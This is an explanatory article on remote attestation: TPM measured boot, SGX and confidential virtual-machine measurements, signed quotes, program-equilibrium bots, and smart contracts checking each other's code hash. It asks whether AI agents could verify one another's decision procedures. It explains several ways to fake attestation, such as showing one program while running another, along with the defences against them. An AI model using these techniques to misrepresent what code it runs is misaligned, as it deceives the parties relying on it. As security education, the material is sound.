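# Remote attestation and code hashes: how programs trust each other by exact match, and whether AI agents could

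## What does it mean to trust a program by its hash?

Remote attestation is a procedure by which a computer proves to a distant party which software it has loaded. The distant party receives a short fingerprint of the code, called the code hash, and compares it with the fingerprint of a program it already accepts. It rarely reads the software. It sends the password or releases the decryption key only if the two fingerprints match exactly. Secure processors, the start-up sequence of many laptops and servers, and programs on blockchains all rely on some form of this comparison.

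In the 1980s, game theorists showed that two programs able to read each other's code could cooperate where players would ordinarily betray each other, provided their code matched exactly. That result is one reason to ask whether AI agents could use attestation to check each other's decision procedures, the rules by which they turn inputs into choices.

### Hash functions

A cryptographic hash function takes a file of any size and returns a number of fixed size. A common choice is SHA-256, one of the functions in NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015) (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology). Its output is 256 bits long, which people usually write as 64 hexadecimal digits. Here is what it returns for two words that differ in one letter, and in fact in one bit, because the standard character codes for "h" and "H" are one bit apart:

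```
hello  2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824
Hello  185f8db32271fe25f561a6fc938b2e264306ec304eda518007d1764826381969
```

Hashes have a fixed length, so the hash of a several-gigabyte operating system is as long as that of a five-letter word. A party that accepts a thousand different programs therefore needs to store only a thousand short numbers.

Trusting a program by its hash also depends on nobody being able to find a collision, which is a pair of different files with the same hash. Collisions must exist, since there are more possible files than hashes. NIST calls its hash functions secure because it is computationally infeasible to find a message that produces a given hash, or two different messages that produce the same one. With SHA-256, an attacker who wants a malicious program with the same hash as an approved one would need about 2^256 attempts by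 brute force. An attacker who writes both programs, gets the harmless one approved and then runs the other needs only some colliding pair, which takes about 2^128 attempts. Both numbers are far out of reach, though researchers have produced collisions for older functions such as MD5 and SHA-1.

Similar files also have dissimilar hashes, as the example shows. Nobody can tell from two hashes alone whether the programs behind them differ by a comma or have nothing in common. This stops an attacker from gradually approaching an approved hash through small edits. It also means that when an honest developer corrects a spelling mistake, the program's new hash matches the approved one no better than the hash of malware would.

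### Two claims behind one match

Suppose a bank's server asks a remote machine for the hash of its software, and the answer is on the bank's list. The match shows only that two numbers are equal. It doesn't by itself establish that the machine is running the listed program or that the program will behave well, both of which the bank wants to know.

The claim "this is the program that is running" depends on where the hash came from. It is reliable if some trustworthy component computed the hash from the code that the machine loaded, but worthless if the machine's owner copied the hash from a website, as anyone could. The claim "this program will behave well" depends on whoever put the hash on the list. Somebody must have examined the program, or at least trusted its maker, and been right. Either claim can fail without the other. A genuine machine may run exactly the approved program, but that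 program may have a serious bug. A fraudulent machine may send the hash of a flawless program while running something else.

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues name the parties in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet protocols. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises that evidence, typically against reference values supplied in advance, such as a list of approved hashes. A relying party then acts on the result. The bank may well be both verifier and relying party, in which case it can simply be called the verifier.

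The evidence starts from a root of trust, the hardware and keys that the verifier must trust without further proof, such as a signing key that the manufacturer put into the chip. If that key leaks, the verifier can no longer trust any evidence that depends on it.

Birkholz and colleagues are careful about the second claim. They speak of systems in a good state "for some value of 'good'", and they distinguish trust, a choice one party makes about another, from trustworthiness, a quality of the other party. In one of their examples, a manufacturer sells devices containing a machine-learning model and does not want customers to copy the model. A protected part of the device must attest to the manufacturer's server before the server releases the model or the key that decrypts it. "Good" here means roughly "will not leak the model". The customer might have a very different idea of good behaviour,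 and the matching hash would not be evidence that the device meets it.

### Cooperation between identical programs

Game theory offers a case in which a match of code does settle how the other program will behave. The setting is the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the player who chooses the row:

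| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does: 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So both defect and get 1 each, when both could have had 3. Any payoffs in the same order create the same dilemma, if mutual cooperation also beats the average of the lone defector's and the lone cooperator's payoffs, here 3 against 2.5 (Grim 1997). When the game repeats, that last condition keeps two players from doing better by taking turns exploiting each other.

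Now let each player submit a program instead of a move. Each program receives the other's source code as input and returns "cooperate" or "defect". One program that a player might submit is this:

```
read the other program's code
if it is identical to my own code, cooperate
otherwise, defect
```

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses the name CliqueBot for a program that cooperates only with its own copies, which form its clique.

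*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) named the general idea. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one per player, such that no player can gain by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. Two copies of CliqueBot are one example. Their texts match, so both cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player switches to any other program, the texts no longer match and the remaining CliqueBot defects. The player who switched then gets 1 if the new program defects and 0 if it cooperates, but can't get 5, because that payoff requires the opponent to cooperate.

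This does not make cooperation inevitable. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) points out that a pair of programs that always defect is also an equilibrium. To cooperate, the players need some way to arrive at the same text, which the equilibrium does not provide.

Tennenholtz extended the method to games with any number of players and moves. Everyone submits the same text, which contains a part and a punishment for each player. Each copy compares the other players' texts with its own and plays its part if they all match. If player 3 has submitted something different, the other copies play the moves that hold player 3 to the lowest payoff they can force. These programs can sustain any outcome that the players could reach by choosing their strategies independently, as long as each player gets at least this minimum.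 In the table above, the minimum is 1.

The idea is older than its name. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, described the same strategy as MIRROR, and added a note that R. P. McAfee had established the result independently in an unpublished article of 1984. Howard imagined a tournament with five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect, in which everyone plays everyone else once. With the payoffs in the table, each defector meets nine opponents that defect and collects 9 points. Each MIRROR collects 3 from each of its four twins and 1 from each of the five defectors, 17 in all. (Howard used slightly different payoffs and got 13 against 9.)

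Howard also worked out how a program can know its own text, which the three lines above don't explain. A program can't simply contain a full copy of itself, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. His solution was a 37-line BASIC program. The first eighteen lines are instructions, the next eighteen repeat those instructions as data, and the last line marks the end. The program needs only one stored copy to check both halves of its opponent, because it goes through that data twice as it reads the opponent line by line. It checks first that the opponent's opening half consists of those lines as instructions, and then that the other half consists of the same lines as data.

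A working system would more likely compare hashes than whole texts. A program cannot in practice carry its own hash as a constant, because writing the hash into the code changes the hash, so it has to compute the hash from a copy of its text or get it from the machine. The equilibrium still holds, but it now also depends on the hash function, because anyone who found an always-defecting program with the same hash as CliqueBot could collect 5 from every copy of CliqueBot.

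### One extra space

If you add a single space to one of two copies of CliqueBot, at a point where the programming language ignores spaces, the two programs still do the same thing with any given input. But each finds that the other's code differs from its own, so both defect. Howard immediately saw that extra spaces would split a population into types that cooperate among themselves and defect against everyone else, although the differences between them are minute. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) call such equilibria "extremely fragile", since a different community of programmers could easily write its own slightly different CliqueBot.

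Comparing what programs do, instead of how their code is written, would fix this problem, but it is impossible in general. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) explains that whether two arbitrary programs behave identically is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. Giving a program a list of acceptable partners helps a little, but somebody has to write the list by hand and include only programs that will cooperate in return, so the program still depends on someone else to choose its partners.

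Theorists have found cleverer substitutes for exact matching. Barasz and colleagues study FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove mathematically that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots can both find this proof because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages. Cooper and colleagues extend another approach, in which a program runs its opponent to see what it does. To keep two such programs from simulating each other forever, each one cooperates outright with some small probability and otherwise runs the other and copies its move. If that probability is 5 per cent, the chain stops after twenty runs on average. Cooper and colleagues prefer simulation partly because proofs about a large neural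 network may be difficult or impossible to find.

These programs tolerate an extra space in the opponent's code. Like programs that check for an exact match, they still need the opponent's real code, because a proof about the wrong program is useless.

### Code shown and code run

In all of these models, each program receives the true code of the other. Tennenholtz arranges this by running both programs on a shared computer, which lets each program read the same file that it executes for the other player. In Howard's tournament, players receive their opponent's program as data, and the possibility of a false listing does not come up. Duclaux and colleagues call full transparency a strong assumption. Their example is a deployed AI model that others can query without being able to see its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

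When two agents run on separate machines, one can send CliqueBot's text or hash while actually running a program that always defects. Against an honest CliqueBot, the defector gets 5 and its opponent gets 0. The original argument for defecting then applies again, because whatever code a player displays and however the other side responds, the player gets more by defecting than by cooperating. Both sides can work this out beforehand, so neither has any reason to believe the code the other displays, and both defect and get 1.

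Howard mentions a parallel from evolutionary biology, an imagined gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them generous towards anyone else with one. The arrangement is vulnerable to mutants that grow the beard but aren't generous. Howard observes that his programs are safe from such mutants because they recognise the code itself, not a label attached to it. That is true inside his tournament, but over a network the code an agent sends is only a label. An agent that sends CliqueBot and runs something else is like the mutant that has the beard without the generosity.

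An agent can't prove what code it is running by reporting a hash, since it can just as easily hash a file it isn't running. The hash has to come from something other than the agent that reads the code as the machine loads it and signs the result with a key the machine's owner cannot use at will. In practice, trusting the hash depends on whether a machine can do this while it is in the owner's building and under the owner's control.

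## How does a machine prove which code it is running?

On an ordinary PC, each program in the startup sequence hashes the next one before running it, and a security chip records the hashes. An enclave is a single program inside a protected part of the processor, and the processor hashes it as it loads. In both cases, the machine then signs the result with a key that its manufacturer has certified.

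### Measured boot

Most PCs contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which is either a separate chip or code that runs in a special mode of the main processor. Other software can reach it only through a fixed set of commands. Inside are the platform configuration registers (PCRs), and no command writes a chosen value into the ones that record start-up. A program can only extend them:

```
new PCR = H(old PCR || H(component))
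```

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || joins two strings of bytes end to end. Osborn and Challener (2013) give the same rule in words and conclude that a PCR value stands for one sequence of extensions. That conclusion holds as long as nobody finds a collision in H.

When a PC starts, its processor first runs a small piece of code called the core root of trust for measurement. Nothing measures this code before it runs, so a verifier has to trust it. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023), an industry standard for PCs, requires that only the manufacturer can change it. Each program after that must measure the next one before handing over control.

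Suppose that the firmware, the boot loader (which finds and starts the operating system) and the kernel (the core of the operating system) all go into one register, which starts at zero:

```
P0 = 000...0
P1 = H(P0 || H(firmware))
P2 = H(P1 || H(boot loader))
P3 = H(P2 || H(kernel))
```

P3 depends on all three components and on their order. If the boot loader came before the firmware, the second value would be H(H(P0 || H(boot loader)) || H(firmware)), which differs from P2 because its input is different. Firmware makers therefore have to keep the order the same at every start, even where the standard lets them choose it. Moving an adapter card to another slot can change a PCR.

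Suppose an attacker has replaced the kernel with a malicious one, M. The boot loader hashes M before running it, so the register already holds Q3 = H(P2 || H(M)) when M takes control. M can extend the register with any value x, but to hide its presence it would need an x for which H(Q3 || x) equals P3, and finding one is infeasible.

M could instead reset the register to zero and then extend it with the hashes of the firmware, the boot loader and the genuine kernel, none of which is secret. The standard therefore forbids resetting the TPM without also restarting the processor, which returns control from M to the root of trust.

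Because extensions cannot be reversed, firmware can keep a secret from the programs that run after it. It first seals the secret, which means encrypting it so that the TPM will decrypt it only while a PCR holds a chosen value. The firmware chooses the PCR's current value. Then, before handing over to the operating system, it extends PCRs 0 to 7 with a fixed separator, which changes their values. No later program can recover the secret until the machine restarts.

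However, the extend rule protects only the entries made before the malicious code ran. A malicious boot loader can't remove its own hash, but it can start a malicious kernel and extend the register with the hash of a genuine one. The Trusted Computing Group warns that malicious boot code can also record events that make it look as if it failed to start and another program took over. So a verifier has to check the entries in order, and can't rely on any that come after an unknown program.

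The TPM relies on other components to collect measurements and supply them, as Birkholz and colleagues note. Measured boot doesn't stop any program from running. If the firmware can't take a required measurement, the standard specifies that it extend PCRs 0 to 7 with an error value, so that the failure isn't mistaken for a normal start.

### PCR 4, PCR 7 and the event log

Real PCs spread the measurements over several registers. PCR 0 is for the manufacturer's firmware, and PCR 2 is for drivers and other code that the owner can add, for instance with an adapter card. PCRs 1 and 3 are for the corresponding settings. PCRs 8 to 15 are for the operating system.

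PCR 4 records the code that takes the machine from its firmware to its operating system, mainly the boot loader and any diagnostic program that runs before it. The firmware hashes each program after copying it into memory but before adjusting the addresses inside it, so the same file gives the same hash wherever it is loaded. PCR 4 can also record attempts to start from a particular device. Older versions of the standard required this even if the attempt ran no new code, so an unbootable disc left in the drive would change the register. Firmware may now omit these attempts if it records that it does so.

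PCR 7 covers Secure Boot, a separate mechanism in which the firmware runs boot code only if it carries an acceptable signature. According to *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, from the open-source firmware project TianoCore, PCR 7 records the Secure Boot policy and the verification authority. The policy includes whether Secure Boot is on, which keys and certificates the machine accepts, and which programs it bans. The authority is the entry, usually a certificate, that the firmware used to approve a piece of boot code. Many Linux systems start through a small program called shim, which records the programs it loads in PCR 4 and the authority that approved them in PCR 7, according to TianoCore's *Other Trusted Boot chains*.

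If a vendor releases a new boot loader signed with the same certificate, register PCR 4 changes but register PCR 7 does not. If someone turns off Secure Boot, PCR 7 changes, but PCR 4 may not. A verifier that checks only PCR 7 accepts any boot loader the certificate's owner has signed, including an old one with a known security hole, unless the machine's list of banned programs includes it.

A PCR value is hard to interpret without more information, because it is a single number left over from what may be dozens of extensions. The firmware therefore also keeps an event log, with one entry for each extension. If the log lists the hashes h1, h2 and h3, the verifier computes

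```
H(H(H(P0 || h1) || h2) || h3)
```

and compares the result with the register's value, which the TPM has signed. The log itself sits in ordinary memory and needs no signature, because changing, removing or reordering its entries would give a different result.

The log also saves the verifier a lot of work. Suppose the verifier accepts ten versions each of the firmware, boot loader and kernel, and all three components are recorded in one register. The register then has 1,000 acceptable final values. With the log, the verifier can look up each hash in a list of thirty, and if a hash isn't on the list, it can tell which component is responsible.

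The verifier should rely on the hashes in the log, not the descriptions next to them. For example, systemd, the start-up software of most Linux distributions, measures some of the tables in which firmware describes the hardware. The log entry has a label such as "smbios:type11", but the hash covers only the table, so an attacker could change the label without affecting the PCR.

systemd's developers added this measurement because the firmware of many real machines fails to take it, although the standard expects it to. One of these tables can contain passwords and other credentials for the operating system, so the omission matters. A verifier that assumed every PC followed the standard would have overestimated what the registers covered.

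systemd can also record user logins, in an additional register that works much like a PCR. Its value depends on who has logged in since the machine started and in what order, so nobody could list the acceptable values in advance. A verifier can still replay the log and check each user.

### Building an enclave

A verifier that uses measured boot to trust one program on a PC must also approve the firmware, boot loader and operating system beneath it. With Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), the verifier needs to trust only the program and the processor. The program runs in an enclave, whose memory the processor protects from all other software, including the operating system. Intel dropped SGX from its PC processors around 2022 and now offers it on servers, according to *Introduction to SGX*, part of the documentation for Gramine, an open-source project for running programs in enclaves.

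An enclave can't load itself, so the untrusted operating system has to do it. Costan and Devadas, in *Intel SGX Explained*, describe how the processor hashes the enclave's contents during loading. In more detail, it works like this:

1. The operating system asks the processor to create an empty enclave of a certain size. The processor starts a SHA-256 computation, and the size is among its first inputs.
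2. The operating system asks the processor to copy in a page, a block of 4,096 bytes. The processor adds a description of the page to the hash: its distance from the start of the enclave, its type, and whether the enclave may read, write or execute it.
3. The operating system asks the processor to measure the page's contents, 256 bytes at a time. Each of the sixteen pieces goes into the hash together with its position.
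4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for every other page.
5. The operating system asks the processor to initialise the enclave. The processor finishes the hash and stores it as MRENCLAVE, the enclave's measurement. It accepts no more pages by this method, and the program can start.

A one-megabyte enclave has 256 pages, which the processor measures in 4,096 pieces. Changing one byte in any piece gives a different MRENCLAVE. So does moving a page, loading the pages in another order, or loading a read-only page as writable. The processor counts positions from the start of the enclave, so the enclave's address in memory has no effect, and the same program can have the same MRENCLAVE on different machines.

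A malicious operating system could skip step 3 for a page and fill it with any content. But the hash would then omit that page's sixteen pieces, so MRENCLAVE wouldn't match the value the verifier expects. If the developer deliberately left the page unmeasured, however, the expected value omits those pieces too, and the verifier can't tell from a match what the page contained.

Costan and Devadas point out that the computer's owner can load any software into an enclave. Remote users protect their data by not sending it to an enclave with the wrong hash. They also note that the operating system can read everything it loads, so the enclave's initial pages shouldn't contain a password or private key. The enclave has to create these secrets or receive them later.

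The processor also stores MRSIGNER, a hash of the key with which the developer signed the enclave.

### Measuring a virtual machine

Many programs are difficult to fit into an enclave, so newer processors can protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. Each gives the virtual machine a launch measurement, which is a SHA-384 hash of 48 bytes:

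| | Intel SGX | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Protects** | One program | A virtual machine | A virtual machine |
| **Launch measurement** | MRENCLAVE | Launch digest | MRTD |
| **Usually covers** | The program's initial code and data | The virtual machine's firmware and initial processor state | The virtual machine's firmware |
| **Registers for later measurements** | None | None, but software can supply a virtual TPM | Four, extended in the same way as PCRs |

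With SEV-SNP, a separate security processor on the AMD chip takes the measurement. For each new page, it hashes together the current digest, the page's address and type, and a hash of the page's contents to get the new digest. TDX builds MRTD much as SGX builds MRENCLAVE, by adding pages and measuring their contents in 256-byte pieces.

In both systems, the memory that the processor measures at launch usually contains only firmware, which then starts a boot loader or kernel from elsewhere. Two virtual machines can therefore have the same launch measurement and run different operating systems. To check the operating system, a verifier needs a further measurement that covers it.

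On SEV-SNP, the host can place the hashes of the kernel, its initial file system and its start-up options in a page that is part of the launch measurement. Suitable firmware refuses to start a kernel that doesn't match its hash, so the launch measurement indirectly covers the kernel. With TDX, the firmware normally extends one of the four runtime registers with the hash of what it loads next. The verifier then checks MRTD to establish that the firmware is trustworthy, and the registers to find out what the firmware started. This is measured boot again, except that the processor has measured the first program in the chain.

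The launch measurement doesn't automatically cover the virtual machine's disk either. The software that starts first has to check the disk or measure it.

### From a measurement to a quote

A measurement inside a machine is of no use to a distant verifier until the machine can report it convincingly. The signed report is a quote. Besides the attester, the verifier and the relying party, Birkholz and colleagues define two roles for parties that supply information in advance. The endorser vouches for the hardware that measures and signs, while the reference value provider supplies the hashes of acceptable software. These roles might be filled as follows:

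| Role | Company laptop with a TPM | SGX enclave in a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| **Attester** | The laptop | The enclave and the processor it runs on |
| **Endorser** | The TPM's manufacturer | Intel |
| **Reference value provider** | The laptop maker and the operating system's vendor | The enclave's developer |
| **Verifier** | The company's security server | The customer's software, or a service from Intel or Microsoft |
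| **Relying party** | The company's network | The customer who wants to send data |

For the laptop, the process goes like this:

1. The verifier sends the laptop a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The laptop passes the nonce to its TPM and asks for a quote of certain registers, for example PCRs 0, 4 and 7.
3. The TPM signs a statement containing the nonce and a hash of the values in those registers.
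4. The laptop sends the quote to the verifier, with the event log and the certificate for the signing key.
5. The verifier follows the chain of certificates to a manufacturer it trusts, then checks the signature and the nonce.
6. It replays the log, confirms that the resulting values agree with the quote, and compares the hashes in the log with its reference values.
7. It tells the relying party whether the laptop passed.

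The manufacturer can supply the reference values for step 6 in a file. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Reference Integrity Manifest Specification* (2024) defines a standard format for such files.

The laptop's owner could try to cheat at step 3 by writing a false statement in the format of a quote and asking the TPM to sign it, since the TPM can sign messages from outside. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) describes the defence. Every statement the TPM itself produces begins with a fixed marker. If a message from outside begins with the same marker, the TPM won't sign it with an attestation key, the type of key it uses for quotes.

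The verifier also has to know that the attestation key belongs to a TPM. Each TPM can produce an endorsement key, which the manufacturer backs with a certificate. If the TPM signed quotes with this key, anyone who received them could recognise the same machine everywhere, so it creates separate attestation keys. To get a certificate for one of these, the owner sends it to a certificate authority along with the endorsement certificate. The authority encrypts a challenge with the endorsement key. Only the TPM with that endorsement key can decrypt the challenge, and it releases the answer only if it also holds the attestation key. Once the authority receives the right answer, it issues the certificate.

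This shows that the key is in a genuine TPM, but not that the TPM is in the laptop whose software it supposedly describes. A platform certificate from the laptop's maker can show that the TPM is in that laptop.

SGX has a different chain. The enclave first asks the processor for a report, which contains MRENCLAVE and 64 bytes that the enclave can choose freely. Only another enclave on the same machine can check this report. The Quoting Enclave, a special enclave for which Intel provides the standard version, checks it and signs a quote that anyone can verify. Gramine's documentation traces the keys back to Intel:

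```
Intel's root key
  certifies, through an intermediate key, the processor's certification key
    which signs the Quoting Enclave's attestation key
      which signs the quote
```

The certification key is specific to a processor and to the version of its security-related firmware, so a verifier can reject a genuine processor that lacks an important fix. Intel vouches for the processor but not for the program in the enclave.

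Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, ran the main checks on an emulated TPM. One PCR held a number standing in for the hash of an AI model. With the right number and a new nonce, the quote passed. After Sokolov extended the PCR with a different number, the signature was still valid but the PCRs no longer matched the reference values. An old quote failed when the verifier sent a new nonce. Sokolov also tied each quote to a record of what an AI agent had done by including a hash of the outcome. The check failed when he substituted another outcome. The experiment shows that the checks distinguish these cases, but Sokolov did not measure an actual model or test how well a real TPM protects its key.

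### Two enclaves that check each other

Two agents that want to cooperate would each need proof of the other's code, and they would also need to know that the quote and the messages come from the same program. Otherwise an attacker could pass on a genuine enclave's quote and then send the messages itself. To prevent this, each enclave usually puts a hash of a new public key into the 64 free bytes of its report.

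The procedure below uses Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Each side chooses a secret number, a or b, and publishes the public key g^a or g^b, where g is a public value in a suitable mathematical group. Both sides can then compute g^(ab), but someone who has seen only the public keys can't feasibly do so.

1. Enclave A chooses a new secret a and sends the public key g^a to enclave B.
2. Enclave B chooses a new secret b and sends g^b to enclave A.
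3. Each enclave hashes both public keys along with a label, "first" for A and "second" for B. It asks its processor for a report that includes this hash.
4. The Quoting Enclave on each machine turns the report into a quote, and A and B exchange quotes.
5. Each enclave checks the other's certificates and signature, and compares the other's MRENCLAVE with the value it expects.
6. Each enclave recomputes the hash from the two public keys and the other side's label, and confirms that it appears in the other's quote.
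7. If every check succeeds, both compute g^(ab), derive encryption keys from it and use these for all further messages. If any check fails, they stop.

The exchange has no separate nonce because the new public keys serve the same purpose. B's quote contains a hash that depends on g^a, so B must have produced it after A chose a. Costan and Devadas show the one-way version, in which a user sends a public key and the enclave returns a signed answer covering that key, its own key and its measurement.

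The labels matter when both enclaves run the same program, as two copies of CliqueBot would. Without them, an attacker could send A's public key and quote back to A. Every check would pass, because the quote is genuine and has the expected MRENCLAVE. The attacker couldn't read A's encrypted messages, but might be able to return them as if they came from a partner. With the labels, A expects a quote marked "second" and rejects its own.

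Step 5 requires each enclave to have an expected value for the other. If both run the same program, each can read its own MRENCLAVE from a report and require the other's to match. Two different programs, A and B, can't practically each contain the other's hash as a constant, because putting B's hash into A changes A's hash, and updating that hash in B changes B's hash again. At least one of them has to receive the expected value after it starts, from a source that the other side must also trust.

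When two machines attest to each other, one also has to reveal information first. Birkholz and colleagues point out that this machine's evidence typically has to be safe to show to a party it doesn't yet trust. A quote can reveal that a machine has outdated firmware, which would help an attacker choose how to attack it.

Developers can add attestation to TLS, the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic. Gramine supports a version called RA-TLS, whose evidence consists of a quote, a hash of a public key created inside the enclave and, optionally, a nonce. The certificate that TLS already exchanges can carry this evidence, so two enclaves can check each other while they set up the connection.

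### A new signature on an old measurement

The nonce proves only that the machine signed the quote recently. Birkholz and colleagues note that the values in a quote may be much older than the signature. If a server started in January and answers a challenge in October, its boot measurements date from January.

This matters because a program can change after it starts. An attacker might exploit a bug in the kernel and take control of it while the PCRs still show the hash of the original file. The Trusted Computing Group mentions a more ordinary case, in which the owner updates an adapter card's firmware while the operating system is running and the old measurement stays in the register until the next start.

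MRENCLAVE has the same limit, since the processor fixes it before the enclave's first instruction runs. The hash doesn't cover anything the enclave receives or computes afterwards, including its users' data and any instructions it reads from a file. On newer versions of SGX, an enclave can even add memory while it runs without changing MRENCLAVE. The handshake confirms that two enclaves started from the expected code and data and that they are talking to each other, but they may have received quite different inputs since they started.

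TDX's runtime registers and systemd's login register can record some later events, but only if the running software reports them. An attacker who controls that software can stop it from reporting. The attacker can't remove the earlier entries, so the verifier sees a correct record that ends just before the attack.

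## How do smart contracts check each other's code?

A smart contract is a program with its own address on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. It can hold money and pay it out according to its code. Before one contract deals with another, it can look up the other's code hash with a single instruction. This requires no security chip, manufacturer's key or signed quote.

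### Code that every node runs

Ethereum is one of the most widely used blockchains for smart contracts. Each full node, a computer that checks the whole ledger, keeps a copy of every account, including its balance, stored data and any code. When someone calls a contract, each full node runs the contract's code on the same input and computes the new balances and data. If a proposed update to the ledger doesn't match that result, the node rejects it.

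An agent on its own machine could display one program's hash and run another, but a contract's owner can't, because the nodes run whatever code the ledger holds at the contract's address, and the hash comes from the same entry. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) observe in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* that a contract's creator no longer controls how it runs after deploying it.

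The root of trust here is the network. Anyone who relies on a code hash must assume that no attacker controls enough of the network to rewrite the ledger, and that the nodes' software runs contracts correctly. According to *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2025), the commitment a contract provides is as strong as the network's cryptographic security.

This protection is expensive because many computers repeat the same work, and users pay a fee, measured in units called gas, for every instruction. The program must give exactly the same result on every node. Anyone can read its code and data, so unlike an enclave, it can't keep a secret such as a private key.

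### EXTCODEHASH

Johnson and Bylica (2018) proposed the EXTCODEHASH instruction in *EIP-1052*, an Ethereum Improvement Proposal. The instruction takes an address and returns the Keccak-256 hash of the code there. Keccak-256 is closely related to the SHA-3 standard and produces a 256-bit hash. Contracts could already copy another contract's code and hash the copy, but this was expensive for large contracts. The new instruction cost 400 gas regardless of the code's size.

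Johnson and Bylica had two uses in mind. A contract may need to check that another contract's code is one of a set of permitted implementations. Or it may analyse a piece of code once and then accept every contract with the same code.

The hash is also up to date, unlike the boot measurements in a quote. A contract can look up a hash and act on it within one transaction, and no other transaction can run in between.

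The instruction returns zero if no account exists at the address. If the account has no code, such as one that a person controls with a private key, the instruction returns the hash of empty data. A new contract also has no code stored at its address until its set-up code finishes. If the contract compared its own hash with another account's before then, it would match any ordinary account, so it has to wait until its deployment is complete.

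### A joint pot

Suppose Alice and Bob can each pay 2 ether, Ethereum's currency, into a pot. A sponsor adds 1 ether for every 2 they pay in, and each of them receives half the total. If both pay, the pot holds 6 ether and each gets back 3, a gain of 1. If only Alice pays, the pot holds 3 ether and each receives 1.5, so Alice loses 0.5 and Bob gains 1.5. If neither pays, nobody gains. Each of them does better by not paying, whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

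Alice and Bob now each put 2 ether into a contract that contains the code below, and each contract stores the other's address as its partner:

```
settle (anyone may call this, but only once):
    if EXTCODEHASH(partner) = EXTCODEHASH(this contract's address):
        pay the 2 ether into the pot
    otherwise:
        return the 2 ether to the owner
```

This is CliqueBot on a public ledger. If Bob deploys any other code, the hashes differ and Alice gets her money back. Unlike Howard's program, the contract doesn't need to contain a copy of its own code. It only has to supply its address, and the nodes look up the hash.

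*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) had already connected Tennenholtz's program equilibrium with Ethereum, because smart contracts can inspect each other. Landis and Schwartzbach add that undecidability is not an obstacle, because a contract only has to check whether another player has deployed exactly contract X.

However, Landis and Schwartzbach are mainly worried about such contracts, because whoever deploys first can use them to make threats. In one example, player 2 has a coin and may give it to player 1, who can then start a nuclear war that would be terrible for both. Player 2 would normally keep the coin, since player 1 has no reason to start the war. But if player 1 first deploys a contract that starts it automatically unless the coin arrives, player 2 does better to hand the coin over. They also examined two published schemes for holding a buyer's payment until a sale is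 complete. In one, a seller could deploy a contract that forced the buyer to dispute the delivery of an item that had arrived, and so lose a deposit.

### When a comment changes the hash

If Bob adds a comment to his copy of the joint-pot program, both contracts will normally return the money. Comments don't affect what a program does, so one might expect the compiler, which translates the source into the bytecode that nodes run, to discard them.

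A comment in a contract's source code affects the bytecode indirectly, through a metadata file. The compiler for Solidity, the main programming language for Ethereum contracts, produces this file, which lists the compiler's version and settings and a hash of each source file. According to Solidity's *Contract Metadata*, the compiler by default appends a hash of the metadata file to the end of the contract's bytecode, so changing a single space in the source produces different bytecode. Changing a comment has the same effect, and renaming the source file can too. Howard's worry about extra spaces therefore applies almost unchanged to Ethereum contracts compiled with the default settings.

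Developers can leave the metadata hash out of the bytecode, and then changing a comment no longer changes the code hash. Sourcify's *We Need to Talk About the On-Chain Metadata Hash* reports that many projects do this, particularly those whose contract addresses depend on the bytecode. Sourcify, a service that matches deployed contracts with their source code, agrees that the metadata hash is too sensitive but would prefer projects to keep it as a fingerprint of the whole compilation.

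Two contracts can also have different hashes even when their source code is identical. Solidity lets programmers mark a value as immutable, which makes it part of the deployed code. If the joint-pot program stored the partner's address this way, Alice's code would contain Bob's address and Bob's would contain Alice's, so the hashes would never match. A participant in the online discussion of *EIP-1052* said that contracts with such values need redesigning before anyone can check them by hash.

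### The same code with different data

So the partner's address has to go into the contract's stored data, which the code hash doesn't cover. Bob can cheat by deploying an exact copy of the program but storing the address of his own ordinary account as the partner. Alice's contract pays because Bob's contract has the same hash as its own. Bob's contract returns his 2 ether because its hash differs from that of his ordinary account. Bob gains 1.5 ether and Alice loses 0.5, although both contracts run identical code.

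To prevent this, Alice's contract also has to check which partner Bob's contract has stored. It can't read another contract's data directly, but it can call a function in Bob's contract that reports the partner's address. The report is reliable only because the hash has already shown that Bob's contract contains the same reporting function as Alice's. Alice's contract should also check that Bob's deposit is there, and both payments should happen in a single transaction, which the nodes either complete or cancel as a whole.

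Even then, it matters which data the program relies on, because the set-up code that runs once at deployment isn't part of the code that stays on the ledger. In an example from Sourcify, two contracts' set-up code chooses the owner in different ways but leaves the same code behind. If the joint-pot program recorded whether it had already paid, Bob could write set-up code that recorded a payment he had never made. Sourcify calls the metadata hash the only foolproof way to verify source code, but it wouldn't expose Bob, because his hand-written set-up code could deploy the same bytecode with the same metadata hash at the end.

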